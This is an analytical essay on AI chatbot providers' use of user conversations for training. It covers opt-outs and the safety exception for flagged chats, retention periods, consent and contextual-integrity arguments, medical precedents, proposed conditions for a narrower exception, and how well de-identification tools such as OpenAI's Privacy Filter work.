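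OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved security specialists access to models that refuse fewer requests about hacking, so that they can analyse malware or find flaws in systems they have permission to test. Under the programme's terms, OpenAI may train on content from Daybreak sessions on a personal account even if the user has turned training off. OpenAI says it does this to strengthen safeguards against cyber misuse. If OpenAI thought it could already train on any opted-out chat for safety purposes, it would have had less need to write this exception. That supports the user's reading, but only weakly, because the clause may be meant for training chatbots, not classifiers.

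Daybreak users get more warning than people whose chats a classifier flags. According to OpenAI, individuals have to apply, verify their identity and set up a physical security key. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, they then have to switch Daybreak on, so they can know before they type anything that the exception will apply. Someone who writes to Claude about suicide or a violent film script cannot know in advance whether a classifier will flag the chat. However, a Daybreak session may contain details of a weakness in another organisation's computers, and that organisation may not know that OpenAI can train on those details.

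The companies also differ on re-identification, which means working out who a de-identified text is about. OpenAI promises not to try this unless the law requires it. Anthropic still reserves the right to link flagged content back to an account to enforce its rules, according to ConductAtlas. OpenAI's promise is stronger as written, but its practical value depends on what else the company keeps, because a provider that still has the original chat for enforcement doesn't need to re-identify the training copy.

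### What an opt-out does not reach

Turning off training limits what a provider may do with some conversations from then on. It leaves a good deal untouched:

- An opt-out does not remove a chat from a model that has already learned from it. Anthropic also continues to use the data in any training run that is already under way.
- OpenAI's promise covers new conversations, so a user who opts out today has no clear assurance about last year's chats. Anthropic promises to leave both old and new chats out of future training, subject to its safety exception.
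- Deleting a ChatGPT conversation does not remove a copy that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the account.
- Rating a single reply may release the entire conversation for training, even if the user opted out long ago.
- OpenAI has separate controls for voice recordings and for the wider contents of a Codex workspace. Someone who uses ChatGPT without signing in can also turn off training, but the choice is saved only in that browser.
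- Opting out does not stop a provider from scanning chats, storing them or opening them for an investigation.

Feedback is probably the easiest of these to trigger by accident. If the woman in the invented case gets a cold or clumsy reply, she may press the thumbs-down button to object to it. Under both companies' terms, she may then have released everything she wrote earlier about her sister, her clinic and her employer. Her rating is especially useful to a developer because it identifies a reply that failed a real person. Anthropic's March 2024 policy described training on feedback when users submitted it "and provide us permission", but the quoted words were gone by February 2025.

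The timing of an opt-out matters too. Suppose a user describes an illness while training is turned on, then later opts out and deletes the chat. OpenAI removes the chat from her account within 30 days, but it may keep a de-identified copy made before she opted out. Anthropic promises not to train future models on a deleted chat. Because it removes user IDs from chats before using them, it needs some other way to find the copy in its training data. Its help pages do not explain how it finds that copy.

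Temporary chats give more protection than the ordinary setting because the user doesn't have to remember to delete them. But if the user saves a temporary ChatGPT conversation, it becomes a regular chat and follows the account's training setting. Anthropic promises not to use incognito Claude chats to improve its models, even if the user allows training on other chats. It does not say whether the safety exception overrides this promise when a classifier flags an incognito chat, and the exception's wording does not distinguish between types of chat.

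OpenAI also advises people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want anyone to review or use. This is reasonable advice for someone pasting in a tax return, but it is of little use to someone who opened the chatbot because she needs to talk about something sensitive.

### How long providers keep the text

Anthropic's 30-day period begins when the user deletes a chat, according to its help page, so a chat that nobody deletes can stay in the account for longer. A deleted chat disappears from the user's history immediately and from the company's back-end storage within 30 days. Anthropic's August 2025 announcement could suggest that the company deletes all chats after a month for people who did not allow training, because it referred to an "existing 30-day data retention period" for them.

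If users allow training, Anthropic may keep their de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years. This applies to chats they start or resume after turning the setting on, so adding one message to an old conversation may make it available for training, including parts they wrote before the policy changed. Anthropic also keeps feedback for five years.

Flagging a chat changes these periods considerably. If Anthropic's systems flag a chat on 5 December 2026 as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text until December 2028 and the classifier's scores until December 2033. A score contains far less information than the chat, but it may still show that a classifier connected someone's chat with, say, violent extremism. If the score is mistaken, the company could keep it for five years after deleting the text needed to correct it.

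Anthropic may keep chats longer than any of these periods to comply with the law, to resolve a dispute, or as necessary to deal with violations of its rules. It may also keep anonymised or de-identified data longer for research and statistics.

OpenAI gives fewer fixed periods. It normally removes deleted chats within 30 days, but if it has banned content or an account for breaking its rules, it may keep the data to protect its services from further abuse. Its policy lists what the company considers in setting a period, such as the sensitivity of the information and the risk of harm from a leak, but gives no end date for banned content. Anthropic's two- and seven-year periods are long, but they at least give users a date they can hold the company to.

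The safety exception also leaves unclear whether Anthropic may train on flagged chats that the user has deleted. Anthropic promises without qualification that it will not train future models on deleted chats, but the exception allows it to train on flagged chats, which it may keep for two years. If a user deletes a flagged chat, the promise implies that Anthropic may store the text but not train on it. That would be a sensible compromise, but nothing in the exception confirms it.

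### How the other large developers compare

Training on users' chats by default is common across the industry. Wheeler noted that Anthropic's switch brought it into line with other major AI providers that used opt-outs. The study by King and colleagues examined the practice in more detail, covering Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The researchers read each company's privacy policies and related documents and recorded how each document answered the same set of questions, drawn mainly from the California Consumer Privacy Act. This let them compare the companies even though they organise their policies differently.

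All six developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some kept the chats indefinitely. The training data could include uploaded files and sensitive information, such as health or biometric data. Four of the six also appeared to include children's chats. King and colleagues found that several developers used customer data from their other products. A company that runs a search engine, a shop or a social network may have far more data to combine with chats than a company that offers only a chatbot.

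Opt-outs are a particular problem for children, who may not understand what they are refusing. OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT with a parent's or guardian's permission, and a parent with a linked account can control the training setting. Anthropic does not allow people under 18 to use Claude, but this keeps children's chats out of the training data only if the company can tell who is a child. Anthropic would treat a 15-year-old who claims to be 20 as an adult until it discovered the child's real age.

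The study is limited by its reliance on company documents, which show what a company reserves the right to do. A company may do less than its terms allow, or break them. Because the documents are often unclear, several findings concern only what developers "appear" to do. King and colleagues did not include xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, or any developer outside the United States. Policies also change quickly, and Anthropic alone has issued versions dated January, July and September 2026 since the study appeared.

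### What an outsider can check

The wording of the terms is fairly easy to check. Anthropic keeps its old policies online, and independent archives such as Open Terms Archive and ConductAtlas store their own copies. The day after Anthropic's August 2025 announcement, Wheeler, who works for Open Terms Archive, described the new default and the exception for flagged chats. ConductAtlas publishes a digital fingerprint of the copy it captures, which would let someone detect a later alteration.

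Summaries of the terms need careful checking. According to a ConductAtlas entry, Anthropic's July 2026 policy lets the company use chats after an opt-out in more circumstances than before, such as when a conversation is flagged. But the site's own side-by-side comparison shows that the January version already had the clause on flagged conversations. ConductAtlas warns that a model generated the summary and that no person has read it.

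Checking whether a provider follows its terms is much harder than reading them. A user can see that her training setting is off and can request a copy of her data, but neither shows whether a particular chat was used for training. Anthropic warns that requests about its training data are complex to carry out and that users' rights over that data are limited. OpenAI's access logs could show who opened a conversation, but the company does not include them in the data controls it offers users.

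In principle, someone could test an opt-out by typing a distinctive made-up sentence into an opted-out chat and later checking whether a new model can complete it. If it can, that would be strong evidence of a breach, but a failure would prove very little, because models do not memorise most text they see only once. The test would work even less well for a classifier, because it only returns a score.

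An auditor inside the company would have a better chance of checking compliance, because she could compare the chats selected for training with the settings of the accounts they came from. Removing account IDs protects users, but it also makes compliance harder to prove, because the auditor can no longer make that comparison from the training set alone. The provider could avoid this problem by recording, before it removes the ID, whether the user had opted out and which exception, if any, it relied on. It could then publish how many opted-out conversations it had used under each exception without revealing whose they were.

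## Consent, and the case for using conversations without it

A provider could keep every promise in its terms and still lack its users' morally meaningful consent. Many people do not know what the terms permit, so accepting them is weak evidence of agreement. A provider could argue instead that safety training prevents enough harm to justify using conversations without consent. This is a serious argument, but it supports a much narrower exception than Anthropic's.

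### What valid consent requires

Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act acceptable, an effect that the philosopher Heidi Hurd called "moral magic". Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, argues in *Murky Consent* (2024) that privacy law lets companies claim this effect without getting meaningful consent. He considers consent meaningful only if people know what they are agreeing to, can weigh the benefits and drawbacks, and choose without coercion or undue manipulation. European law also requires that consent be for a specific purpose and that people be able to withdraw it.

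Few users are likely to have the information. *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read* (Cawley, 2026) gives a reading time that is manageable for one service but not for every service a person uses. Even reading the main policy would not be enough. King and colleagues analysed 28 documents to learn how six developers used chats, and in nearly every case the secondary documents described practices that the main policy left out.

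A notice detailed enough to be accurate is too long to understand, but a shorter one omits the details that matter. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) calls this the transparency paradox. Anthropic's July 2026 summary of its changes, for example, told users they controlled training but left out flagged chats.

Many people also do not know how their conversations are used. DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 US adults, conducted in June 2026, found that 53% did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo promotes a rival chatbot service as more private, so it had an interest in the result. But an independent study, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (Kwesi, Cao and colleagues, 2026), found similar confusion among 354 US adults who use chatbots for emotional support. Some could not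 tell whether their chats would train only their own chatbot or everyone's. Even Solove writes on the blog of his company, TeachPrivacy, that after 25 years of studying privacy he does not know enough to make thoughtful privacy choices.

Default settings weaken the claim that users chose freely, because someone who never opens the settings page has not decided anything. Anthropic's 2025 pop-up was better because it made existing users choose, but the deadline gave anyone in the middle of a task a reason to click quickly. Solove sees the same problem with cookie notices, which people accept to make them go away. Users who declined training in the pop-up were still subject to the safety exception, and a user who objected to that exception would have had to give up her personal account.

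The timing of consent also matters. The woman in the invented case accepted the terms months before she had anything painful to write. When she wrote her message, she was in no state to weigh the risks, and the chatbot's manner may have encouraged her to say more. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) reports interviews in which almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and most took no steps to protect their privacy.

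The terms are also weak on purpose and withdrawal. "AI safety research" is too broad to tell a user what she is agreeing to, and a provider can change its terms later. Solove cites an analysis of 122 leading websites, all of which reserved the right to change their terms unilaterally. Better drafting could fix much of this, but it could not make withdrawal complete, because a chat's influence remains in a trained model after the user changes her mind.

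These faults all concern people who said yes or said nothing. Opting out is a refusal, which does not have to meet the same tests as consent. A surgeon must stop when a patient refuses an operation, even if the patient does not understand it. The terms a user accepted may have included the exception, but she probably never read that clause, so the switch she went looking for and turned off is much stronger evidence of her wishes. The exception therefore needs a justification that does not depend on her consent.

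### What users expect

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked 300 US ChatGPT users to rate how appropriate it would be for an organisation to receive their conversations in different scenarios. The scenarios differed in recipient, purpose, subject matter and safeguards, and each participant rated 30 of them on a 100-point scale.

Sharing chats without telling the user scored about four points lower than asking first. Leaving in personal information lowered the score by about two points, and failing to anonymise the chats lowered it by about one. The purpose of the sharing made no detectable difference, even when it was fighting terrorism or studying the risks of AI. This counts against any provider's expectation that users will accept training more readily because it is for safety.

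Telling people that their data had been collected scored almost the same as asking them beforehand, but neither approach persuaded people. The baseline scenario scored only about 41, even with prior consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal information. The similar scores may therefore offer only weak support for a well-publicised exception.

The scenarios involved sharing chats with another organisation, which may bother people more than training by the company they already use. Participants also had to take in seven details at once, so some may have overlooked the purpose of the sharing. The study is good evidence that users dislike secrecy, but weaker evidence that they don't care why a company wants their chats.

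### The shared ChatGPT conversations

In August 2025, thousands of ChatGPT conversations appeared in search engines. Users had shared them through a ChatGPT feature and selected an option to make them discoverable. *ChatGPT Leaks* (Dissent, 2025), a post on the privacy site PogoWasRight, reproduces Shipra Sanganeria's summary of the incident. The option came with an explanation that the chat could then appear in web searches. Even so, the indexed chats included passport numbers, medical records and employment histories, according to Tran and colleagues. OpenAI removed the feature after a public backlash.

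The tick box was a far better request for consent than a privacy policy. It was brief, covered one purpose, appeared when the user had to decide, and did nothing unless she selected it. Some people may have wanted an audience. Others probably thought "discoverable" meant visible to friends with the link, or forgot what they had typed 40 messages earlier. We cannot tell from the leaked chats alone how many people made each mistake. But if a one-line explanation beside a tick box can fail, a provider should not assume users have understood a clause about flagged conversations in a long policy.

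### People the user cannot speak for

The woman can agree to risks to herself but not on behalf of the sister whose illness she describes. Such cases must be common. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), one survey participant said they took worries about relationships and family issues to a chatbot because it was easier than telling other people.

The woman should not need her sister's permission to ask for help, since people have always discussed their relatives with doctors and friends. But the sister's interest in privacy grows when a company copies the conversation for its own purposes. The company then has a reason to remove details about the sister, even if the woman has agreed to training, and to discard the chat if it would make no sense without them.

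Children need separate treatment because they cannot legally consent to training, as King and colleagues point out. More than 70% of US teenagers turn to AI chatbots for companionship, according to research by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media, cited in PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*. King and colleagues found that the developers' policies differed widely in May 2025. Microsoft excluded signed-in users under 18 from training, and Google trained on the chats of 13- to 18-year-olds only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI did not describe any separate treatment for teenagers.

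A parent's permission only partly solves the problem of consent for children's chats. A teenager may be writing about violence by the same parent who controls the training setting. She may also have told the chatbot about her sexuality because she has not told her parents. Excluding children's chats by default avoids these conflicts, but it leaves safety systems with fewer examples of how children write. Developers can fill some of the gap with synthetic dialogues and chats that young people volunteer, as YouthSafe did.

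### Two alternatives to relying on consent

Solove does not think longer notices or more tick boxes will fix privacy consent. He worries that express consent may even make matters worse, since a company that has it on record may feel entitled to do more with the data. He proposes treating most privacy consent as "murky", meaning it gives a company only a weak, limited licence. The company would have to obtain consent appropriately, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests ahead of its own and avoid unreasonable risks.

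Solove argues that if people would not reasonably expect a company to train AI on their data, adding a sentence to the privacy notice does not make the training acceptable. A user who has opted out has an even stronger complaint, because the provider's own setting led her to expect that it would not train on her chats.

The duty to put users first is harder to apply to safety training, because most of the benefit goes to other people. If loyalty to users rules out any use that mainly helps others, it would rule out much worthwhile research. Solove also asks whether a practice creates an unreasonable risk to society, and a defender of the exception could argue that leaving dangerous models unimproved is such a risk.

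Nissenbaum starts from the setting in which people share information. In Nissenbaum (2004), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, she argues that privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that suit that setting. A patient expects her doctor to show her records to a specialist, but would be shocked if the doctor sold them to a marketing company. The theory, called contextual integrity, describes each flow of information by five elements. Applied to the invented case, they look like this:

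| | When she writes to the chatbot | When the provider trains on the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The woman | The provider |
| Recipient | The chatbot | A reviewer and the staff who train the model |
| Subjects | The woman, her sister and others she mentions | The same people |
| Information | Her messages in full | An edited and labelled copy |
| Condition | She wants a reply | The provider wants a better safety system |

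Nearly everything about the flow of information changes, although the text may hardly differ. The provider therefore has to justify the new flow afresh, though the change alone does not make it wrong. Nissenbaum's method is to identify the setting, work out its established rules, and then judge the new flow by general moral principles and the setting's purpose.

It is hard to decide what kind of setting a chatbot conversation is. If the woman is doing something like talking to a counsellor, the rule is confidentiality, with exceptions for preventing serious harm. If she is looking up information, Nissenbaum's analogy is a library, which should keep search records confidential and perhaps delete them promptly. A provider might prefer to compare the chat to a software fault report, but that comparison suits a complaint about broken code better than a message about suicide. Nissenbaum also argues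 that private funding does not make every online activity commercial, since people hold private hospitals to medical standards too.

Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, apply the theory to companies that report users to the police without a request from the authorities. Because chatbots have no settled norms yet, they start from their own rule that a provider should use conversations only to produce replies unless it can justify another use. They accept scanning and review to prevent abuse if the company discloses their scope and standards, but they set much stricter conditions for giving chats to the police. On that approach, a user who accepts a classifier's scan has not accepted everything that might follow from it, and training would need its own justification.

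### The argument for a safety exception

A defender of the exception could argue as follows:

1. Chatbots can contribute to suicide, violence and other serious harm, and better safety systems can prevent some of it.
2. Developers need real conversations to build those systems.
3. The provider already stores and scans the chats, so training on the flagged ones adds little intrusion.
4. If an opt-out covered flagged chats, people who misuse chatbots would opt out, and the provider would lose the examples it most needs.
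5. A company may use someone's words without consent if this prevents serious harm, costs that person little, and would fail if the company had to ask.

Therefore, a provider may train on flagged chats even after the user has opted out.

Better systems could almost certainly prevent serious harm in some cases. Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) cites a survey in which three in ten US adults used digital tools, including chatbots, for their mental health. With that many users, even a small improvement in the replies could save lives. But experts do not always agree on what counts as an improvement. Platformer notes that there is little agreement on what developers should do when a user expresses thoughts of self-harm, and that people can easily ignore a helpline number.

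More training data would not address every failure, either. In June 2025, OpenAI suspended an account whose owner had used it to discuss gun violence, but did not notify the police. In February 2026, according to Cheon and colleagues, the owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had already found the account, so a more accurate classifier would not have settled the hardest question, which was what to do next.

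Whether developers need real conversations depends on the harm. Real traffic greatly improved OpenAI's 2022 classifier for self-harm, while Anthropic has since trained a weapons classifier on synthetic conversations. Even where developers need real chats, they may not need those of people who opted out. Only 14% of the participants whom Kwesi and colleagues asked about training opt-outs had used one for emotional conversations. The sample was small and recruited online, but the result suggests that a provider that trains on chats by default would still have plenty from distressed users without overriding anyone's opt-out.

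The added intrusion is probably small for most people, since nobody will recognise them. But compared with an automatic scan, training can add a human reader and years of storage. The risk also varies greatly from person to person. A reviewer who happens to know the woman's sister could do serious damage with a single chat. Some people also object to a company using their words against their express wishes, even if nothing bad comes of it, and that objection is reasonable.

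Some misusers would opt out of having their chats used for training, but this would not help them avoid detection, because the provider would still scan their chats and could still close their accounts. They would gain only by keeping a successful trick out of the training data, so that it works for longer. Few people plan that far ahead, but those who do may be the most skilled, and their conversations may be more useful to a developer than thousands of clumsy attempts.

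The argument needs both its second and fourth premises, but they tend to hold for different conversations. Real chats matter a great deal for detecting suicidal thoughts, but people in distress have no reason to keep their chats out of a training set in order to do harm. People seeking weapons do have that reason, but synthetic data have worked well for detecting those requests. Both premises are most plausible for new jailbreaks and new kinds of fraud, which developers may not be able to anticipate. The argument therefore gives reasonable support to an exception for confirmed attempts at misuse, but little to one that includes people asking for help.

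### What medicine allows without consent

The fifth premise is a moral claim, and medicine offers the best precedents for it. Public health agencies collect information about disease without asking every patient, because an agency that counted only volunteers could miss an outbreak. Under guideline 12 of the World Health Organization's guidelines on such surveillance (WHO, 2017), people have an obligation to contribute when officials need reliable, valid and complete data and the relevant protection is in place. In those circumstances, "informed consent is not ethically required".

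The guidelines also require agencies to secure identifiable data and communicate surveillance results to the relevant audiences. The list published by The Communication Initiative calls for careful scrutiny when surveillance concerns people who are especially susceptible to disease, harm or injustice, so that the surveillance does not add unnecessary burdens. Nancy Ondrusek, who manages research and ethics at Public Health Ontario, welcomed the guidelines in the Canadian Medical Association Journal as both an ethical case for surveillance and a set of safeguards against its misuse.

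Safety training does not fit guideline 12 very well, because it rarely needs complete data. Missing cases can distort a count of infections, but a classifier can learn from a sample if it has enough varied examples. The guideline fits measurement better, such as estimating how many users show signs of suicidal planning. But a provider can count those users with an automatic scan, without putting their chats in a training set.

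A second precedent is the learning health system, in which hospitals study their ordinary care to improve it. *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System* (Faden, Kass and colleagues, 2013) argues that patients have some obligation to contribute to this learning, because they benefit from what hospitals learned from earlier patients. Under this framework, hospitals can do some low-risk learning without each patient's express consent, but riskier activities still require it. Chatbot users are in a similar position, because earlier users' conversations helped make today's replies safer.

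Hospitals, though, owe their patients duties that chatbot companies do not owe their users. Nissenbaum argues that although patients rarely grasp the details, medical consent works because they can rely on doctors' training, professional codes, licensing and oversight by peers. Chatbot users have few such assurances. The company that wants the data usually decides whether the use is necessary, how much risk is acceptable and whether it has followed its own rules.

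The company also profits from this work, which gives it a reason to overestimate how much data it needs, so an outsider should check. Profit does not make the work wrong, since drug companies also profit from useful medicines.

AI companies also differ from public health agencies in enforcement. Guideline 17 in WHO's *Annex 4. Ethical considerations in public health surveillance* advises against sharing identifiable data with agencies that are likely to use it to take action against individuals. AI companies both collect such data and act on it. In September 2026, according to Cheon and colleagues, police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic had detected the messages and contacted the authorities. Reporting such a threat may well be right, but a company that does so cannot ask for the trust that people give a health agency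 whose data are kept from the police.

### Facebook's emotion experiment

In the best-known case of a technology company treating its terms as consent to research, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week in January 2012, showing some of them fewer positive posts and others fewer negative ones. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reported that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote more negatively themselves, though the effect was tiny. The study drew a strong public backlash.

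The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Forbes then reported that Facebook had added "research" to the policy's list of data uses four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, did not require a full ethics review because Facebook had collected the data for its own purposes. The journal later published an expression of concern but noted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US federal rules for research on people.

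Facebook's experiment was worse in one respect, because it set out to alter people's moods, whereas training on an old chat does nothing to the person who wrote it. The weakness in oversight is the same, however. A university researcher who wanted to study messages from suicidal people would normally need approval from an ethics board, but a company can do similar work on its own users under a clause that mentions "AI safety research".

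### Objections and replies

Most of the people affected may have done nothing wrong, because a classifier can easily flag more harmless chats than harmful ones. A provider can reply that training on these harmless chats helps to reduce false alarms, which would benefit the nurses and crime writers whose chats are wrongly flagged. That is a good reason to ask for their consent, and many might agree. But it is a weak justification for overriding a refusal, since people who have done nothing wrong have not given up any claim to privacy.

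**The purposes will widen.** Anthropic's exception widened in 2025, and police referrals can widen in the same way. Cheon and colleagues examined 27 public documents from six US companies and found that no company made clear whether its broad sharing provisions or its narrower safety notices took precedence. A provider could meet new dangers without an open-ended clause by announcing each new purpose and applying it only to later chats. This would still allow for uses that nobody could have listed in 2024.

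**People in crisis may stop seeking help.** This is the most serious objection, because an exception that drove suicidal people away could lead to more deaths than it prevented. Speaking of Suicide (2025), a website on suicide prevention, reports that many people keep suicidal thoughts secret because they expect that whoever they tell will call the police, who may take them to hospital against their will. One participant in the study by Kwesi and colleagues worried that the same could happen if they were too honest with a chatbot.

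The best available measurement of a deterrent effect is indirect. Kwesi and colleagues asked participants how various controls would change their willingness to use a chatbot for emotional conversations, and how protected each control would make them feel. The odds of a higher willingness rating were about 70% lower for a training opt-out than for a button to delete a conversation, and the odds of a higher protection rating were about 75% lower. Some participants did not understand the opt-out, and it reminded others that the company wanted their data. Overall, about one in six participants doubted that any control would protect them.

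These results do not show that training keeps people away from chatbots. The study compared controls with one another, and participants imagined a choice rather than making one in a crisis. They all already used chatbots for emotional support, so the sample excluded anyone whom the fear had put off completely. The researchers also did not test an opt-out with a safety exception.

People's behaviour suggests that the deterrent effect is small so far. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT and about 27% had used it for mental health support. DuckDuckGo found that 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, relative, colleague or clinician. But many of these people may not know how providers use their chats. If the exception deters few people only because few have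 heard of it, publicising it properly, as fairness requires, could increase the harm.

### Conditions that both sides might accept

Defenders and critics of the exception could probably agree on a narrower version of it, with these conditions:

1. **Separate misuse from distress.** The exception would cover chats that a person has confirmed as attempts to cause serious harm to others. A chat that only triggered a helpline banner would stay out of training unless the user agreed to its use.
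2. **Ask people in distress later.** A provider could invite users to donate a conversation once the crisis has passed, and let them edit it first. In *Disclose with Care* (2026), a study of 188 people interviewed by a chatbot on a sensitive topic, AI-assisted editing reduced the personal information in transcripts without making them less useful.
3. **Show that the chats are necessary.** For each type of harm, the provider would first try synthetic data, public datasets and chats from users who allow training. It would publish enough of the results for outsiders to judge whether these fell short.
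4. **Limit the purpose.** A chat flagged for fraud could help train a model to detect or refuse fraud. Using it for general research, or to improve the chatbot in other ways, would need separate permission.
5. **Explain the exception beside the opt-out switch.** One sentence there would reach far more of the people concerned than a paragraph in the privacy policy. The provider would also tell users when it had used one of their chats, unless this would help someone evade detection.
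6. **Keep training apart from enforcement.** Staff could still act on the original conversation if it revealed a real threat, but nobody could use the training copy to identify or punish its author.
7. **Protect people who cannot agree.** The provider would exclude children's chats from the exception and remove details about third parties, or discard the chat if it could not.
8. **Let an independent body check.** It would need access to the selected chats and the power to stop a use, and it would publish how many opted-out conversations the provider had used and why.

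Providers would lose the most under the first condition, because chats about suicide are among the most useful real examples. People who agree to donate theirs may also differ from those who refuse, for instance because they have recovered or had a better experience with the chatbot. A provider would have to measure that difference before claiming that donated chats are not enough. Critics would have to accept that a person who tried to defraud someone could no longer keep that chat out of training by opting out.

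## What removing identifying details can and cannot do

Even under a narrow safety exception, a provider would have to remove details about the woman's sister and stop anyone from using the training copy to identify its author. Software can remove most names and numbers, but it is much worse at removing the ordinary facts that together let a colleague or a language model with web search work out who wrote a chat.

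### From a raw chat to a training copy

A thorough provider would de-identify a chat in five steps:

1. It unlinks the account by removing the username, email address and account number stored with the chat.
2. Software detects names, phone numbers, addresses and similar details in the text.
3. The software replaces each detail with a placeholder or a realistic false value.
4. A person or a model generalises what is left, for instance by changing "34" to "in her thirties".
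5. Someone checks the result by trying to work out who wrote it.

Suppose the woman in the invented case writes the message in the first row of this table.

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I've worked the night desk at Harlow Marine for six years and nobody there knows. Dr Osei at Fernbank Clinic says it's what my sister Ruth had. Ruth got better and went back to coaching junior rowing. I don't think I will. I keep thinking about Friday, after my shift. |
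| After replacement | I've worked the night desk at COMPANY for six years and nobody there knows. DOCTOR at CLINIC says it's what my sister PERSON A had. PERSON A got better and went back to coaching junior rowing. I don't think I will. I keep thinking about DATE, after my shift. |
| After generalisation | I've worked nights at a company for several years and nobody there knows. A doctor says it's what my sister had. She got better and went back to coaching a youth sport. I don't think I will. I keep thinking about later this week, after my shift. |

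A colleague who read the second version would probably recognise her. The third is safer, but her sister would still recognise her at once. Someone who knew only which town she lived in could also narrow the search a long way. Suppose the town has 100,000 adults, of whom one in 50 works nights, one in 100 has a sister who coaches a youth sport, and one in 50 has a sister who has had this illness. If these facts were unrelated, we would expect only 0.4 people to match all three by chance, so she would probably be the only one.

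The final check is difficult because the tester has to guess what a future reader will already know. A separate legal test determines whether the third version still counts as personal data in Europe.

Unlinking can also be incomplete. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily do not see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, according to Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*.

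### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that detects and masks personal details. The company says it runs a Privacy Filter model on chats before contractors read them. According to its model card (OpenAI, 2026), the filter looks for eight kinds of detail: names of private individuals, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, private web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. It labels each token (a word or piece of a word) using the text on both sides, then joins the labelled tokens into complete names or numbers.

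The filter's eight categories do not include employers, clinics or diagnoses, so the released version would probably mask "Ruth" and "Dr Osei" but leave "Harlow Marine" and "Fernbank Clinic". Developers can train the filter to follow a different policy. OpenAI uses a version with further training in its own work, and that version may cover more.

On a large synthetic benchmark, the filter found 98% of the tokens that belonged to personal details, and 94% of the tokens it marked were correct. On a synthetic set of medical consultations and legal questions, which is closer to the woman's message, it found 80%, and only 41% of the tokens it marked were correct. The second figure is low partly because the dataset labels only details about the author as personal. That is less worrying here, since a provider would want the filter to mask the sister's name too.

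An outside evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), gave the filter an F1 score of 0.46 out of 1 on the same medical and legal set and 0.60 on customer support text. OpenAI found that training the filter on a tenth of the medical and legal examples raised its recall to 96%, so its internal version may do much better on the kinds of text it was trained on. But neither the model card nor the announcement gives results for real ChatGPT conversations.

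OpenAI also tested how much the filter relies on clues such as "my home landline number" next to the number itself. These are the shares of each type of detail it found in short synthetic English examples:

| Type of detail | Clue before it | Clue after it | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Phone numbers | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Dates | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Addresses | 41% | 37% | 21% |
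| All eight types | 86% | 71% | 58% |

The weak result for addresses matters because a street or building can identify someone without a name. The filter also misses details when the text that explains them is far away. In one test, a writer said a code word would stand for an account number, then gave the number much later. The filter missed the number more often as the gap grew. This problem is probably common, because people in long chats often rely on things they said earlier.

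OpenAI says that Privacy Filter "is not an anonymization tool". It warns that the filter may miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials, and recommends human review for medical and legal text. Reviewers can catch identifying details that the filter missed, but they have to read those details to do so.

### What a 98% detection rate means for one chat

Suppose a filter catches each identifier with a probability of 98%, and a chat contains ten. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one identifier remains is:

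1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 18%

With 30 identifiers, the chance rises to about 45%. A long conversation about a family could easily contain that many.

Misses are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that fails to recognise an unusual surname will probably fail every time the name appears. If a chat's ten identifiers were always missed together, 2% of chats would keep all ten and the rest would keep none. If no two were ever missed in the same chat, 20% of chats would keep exactly one. Clustering therefore reduces the number of people affected but exposes each of them more.

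The risk may also fall repeatedly on the same people. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that language models can miss ambiguous names, and cites earlier evidence of demographic bias in other name detectors. If a filter catches only 80% of one person's identifiers, the chance that it misses at least one of ten is 89%, even if the chance for the average user is 18%. Detectors also miss more identifiers in unfamiliar kinds of text. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), the recall of Presidio, a widely used detector, fell from 89% to 78% when the researchers changed the type of text.

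OpenAI's 98% is also a rate per token, so it doesn't quite fit this calculation. If a filter masks most of an address but leaves the street name, it scores well per token and still reveals where someone lives.

### Sensitive details that are not identifiers

Real chat logs contain a lot of personal information that a search for names and numbers will miss. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) examined 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, whose creators had already used Presidio to remove personal details. A second detector still found such details in more than 70% of the conversations. The researchers then had GPT-4 label sensitive topics and checked samples by hand. Almost 15% of the conversations mentioned something sensitive, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that fell outside the usual categories of personal details.

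The 70% figure probably overstates how many people are at risk, because the detector also flagged organisations and the names of fictional characters. WildChat offered free access without an account, which may have attracted people with something to hide. Even so, the study is good evidence that one pass of redaction misses many identifying details.

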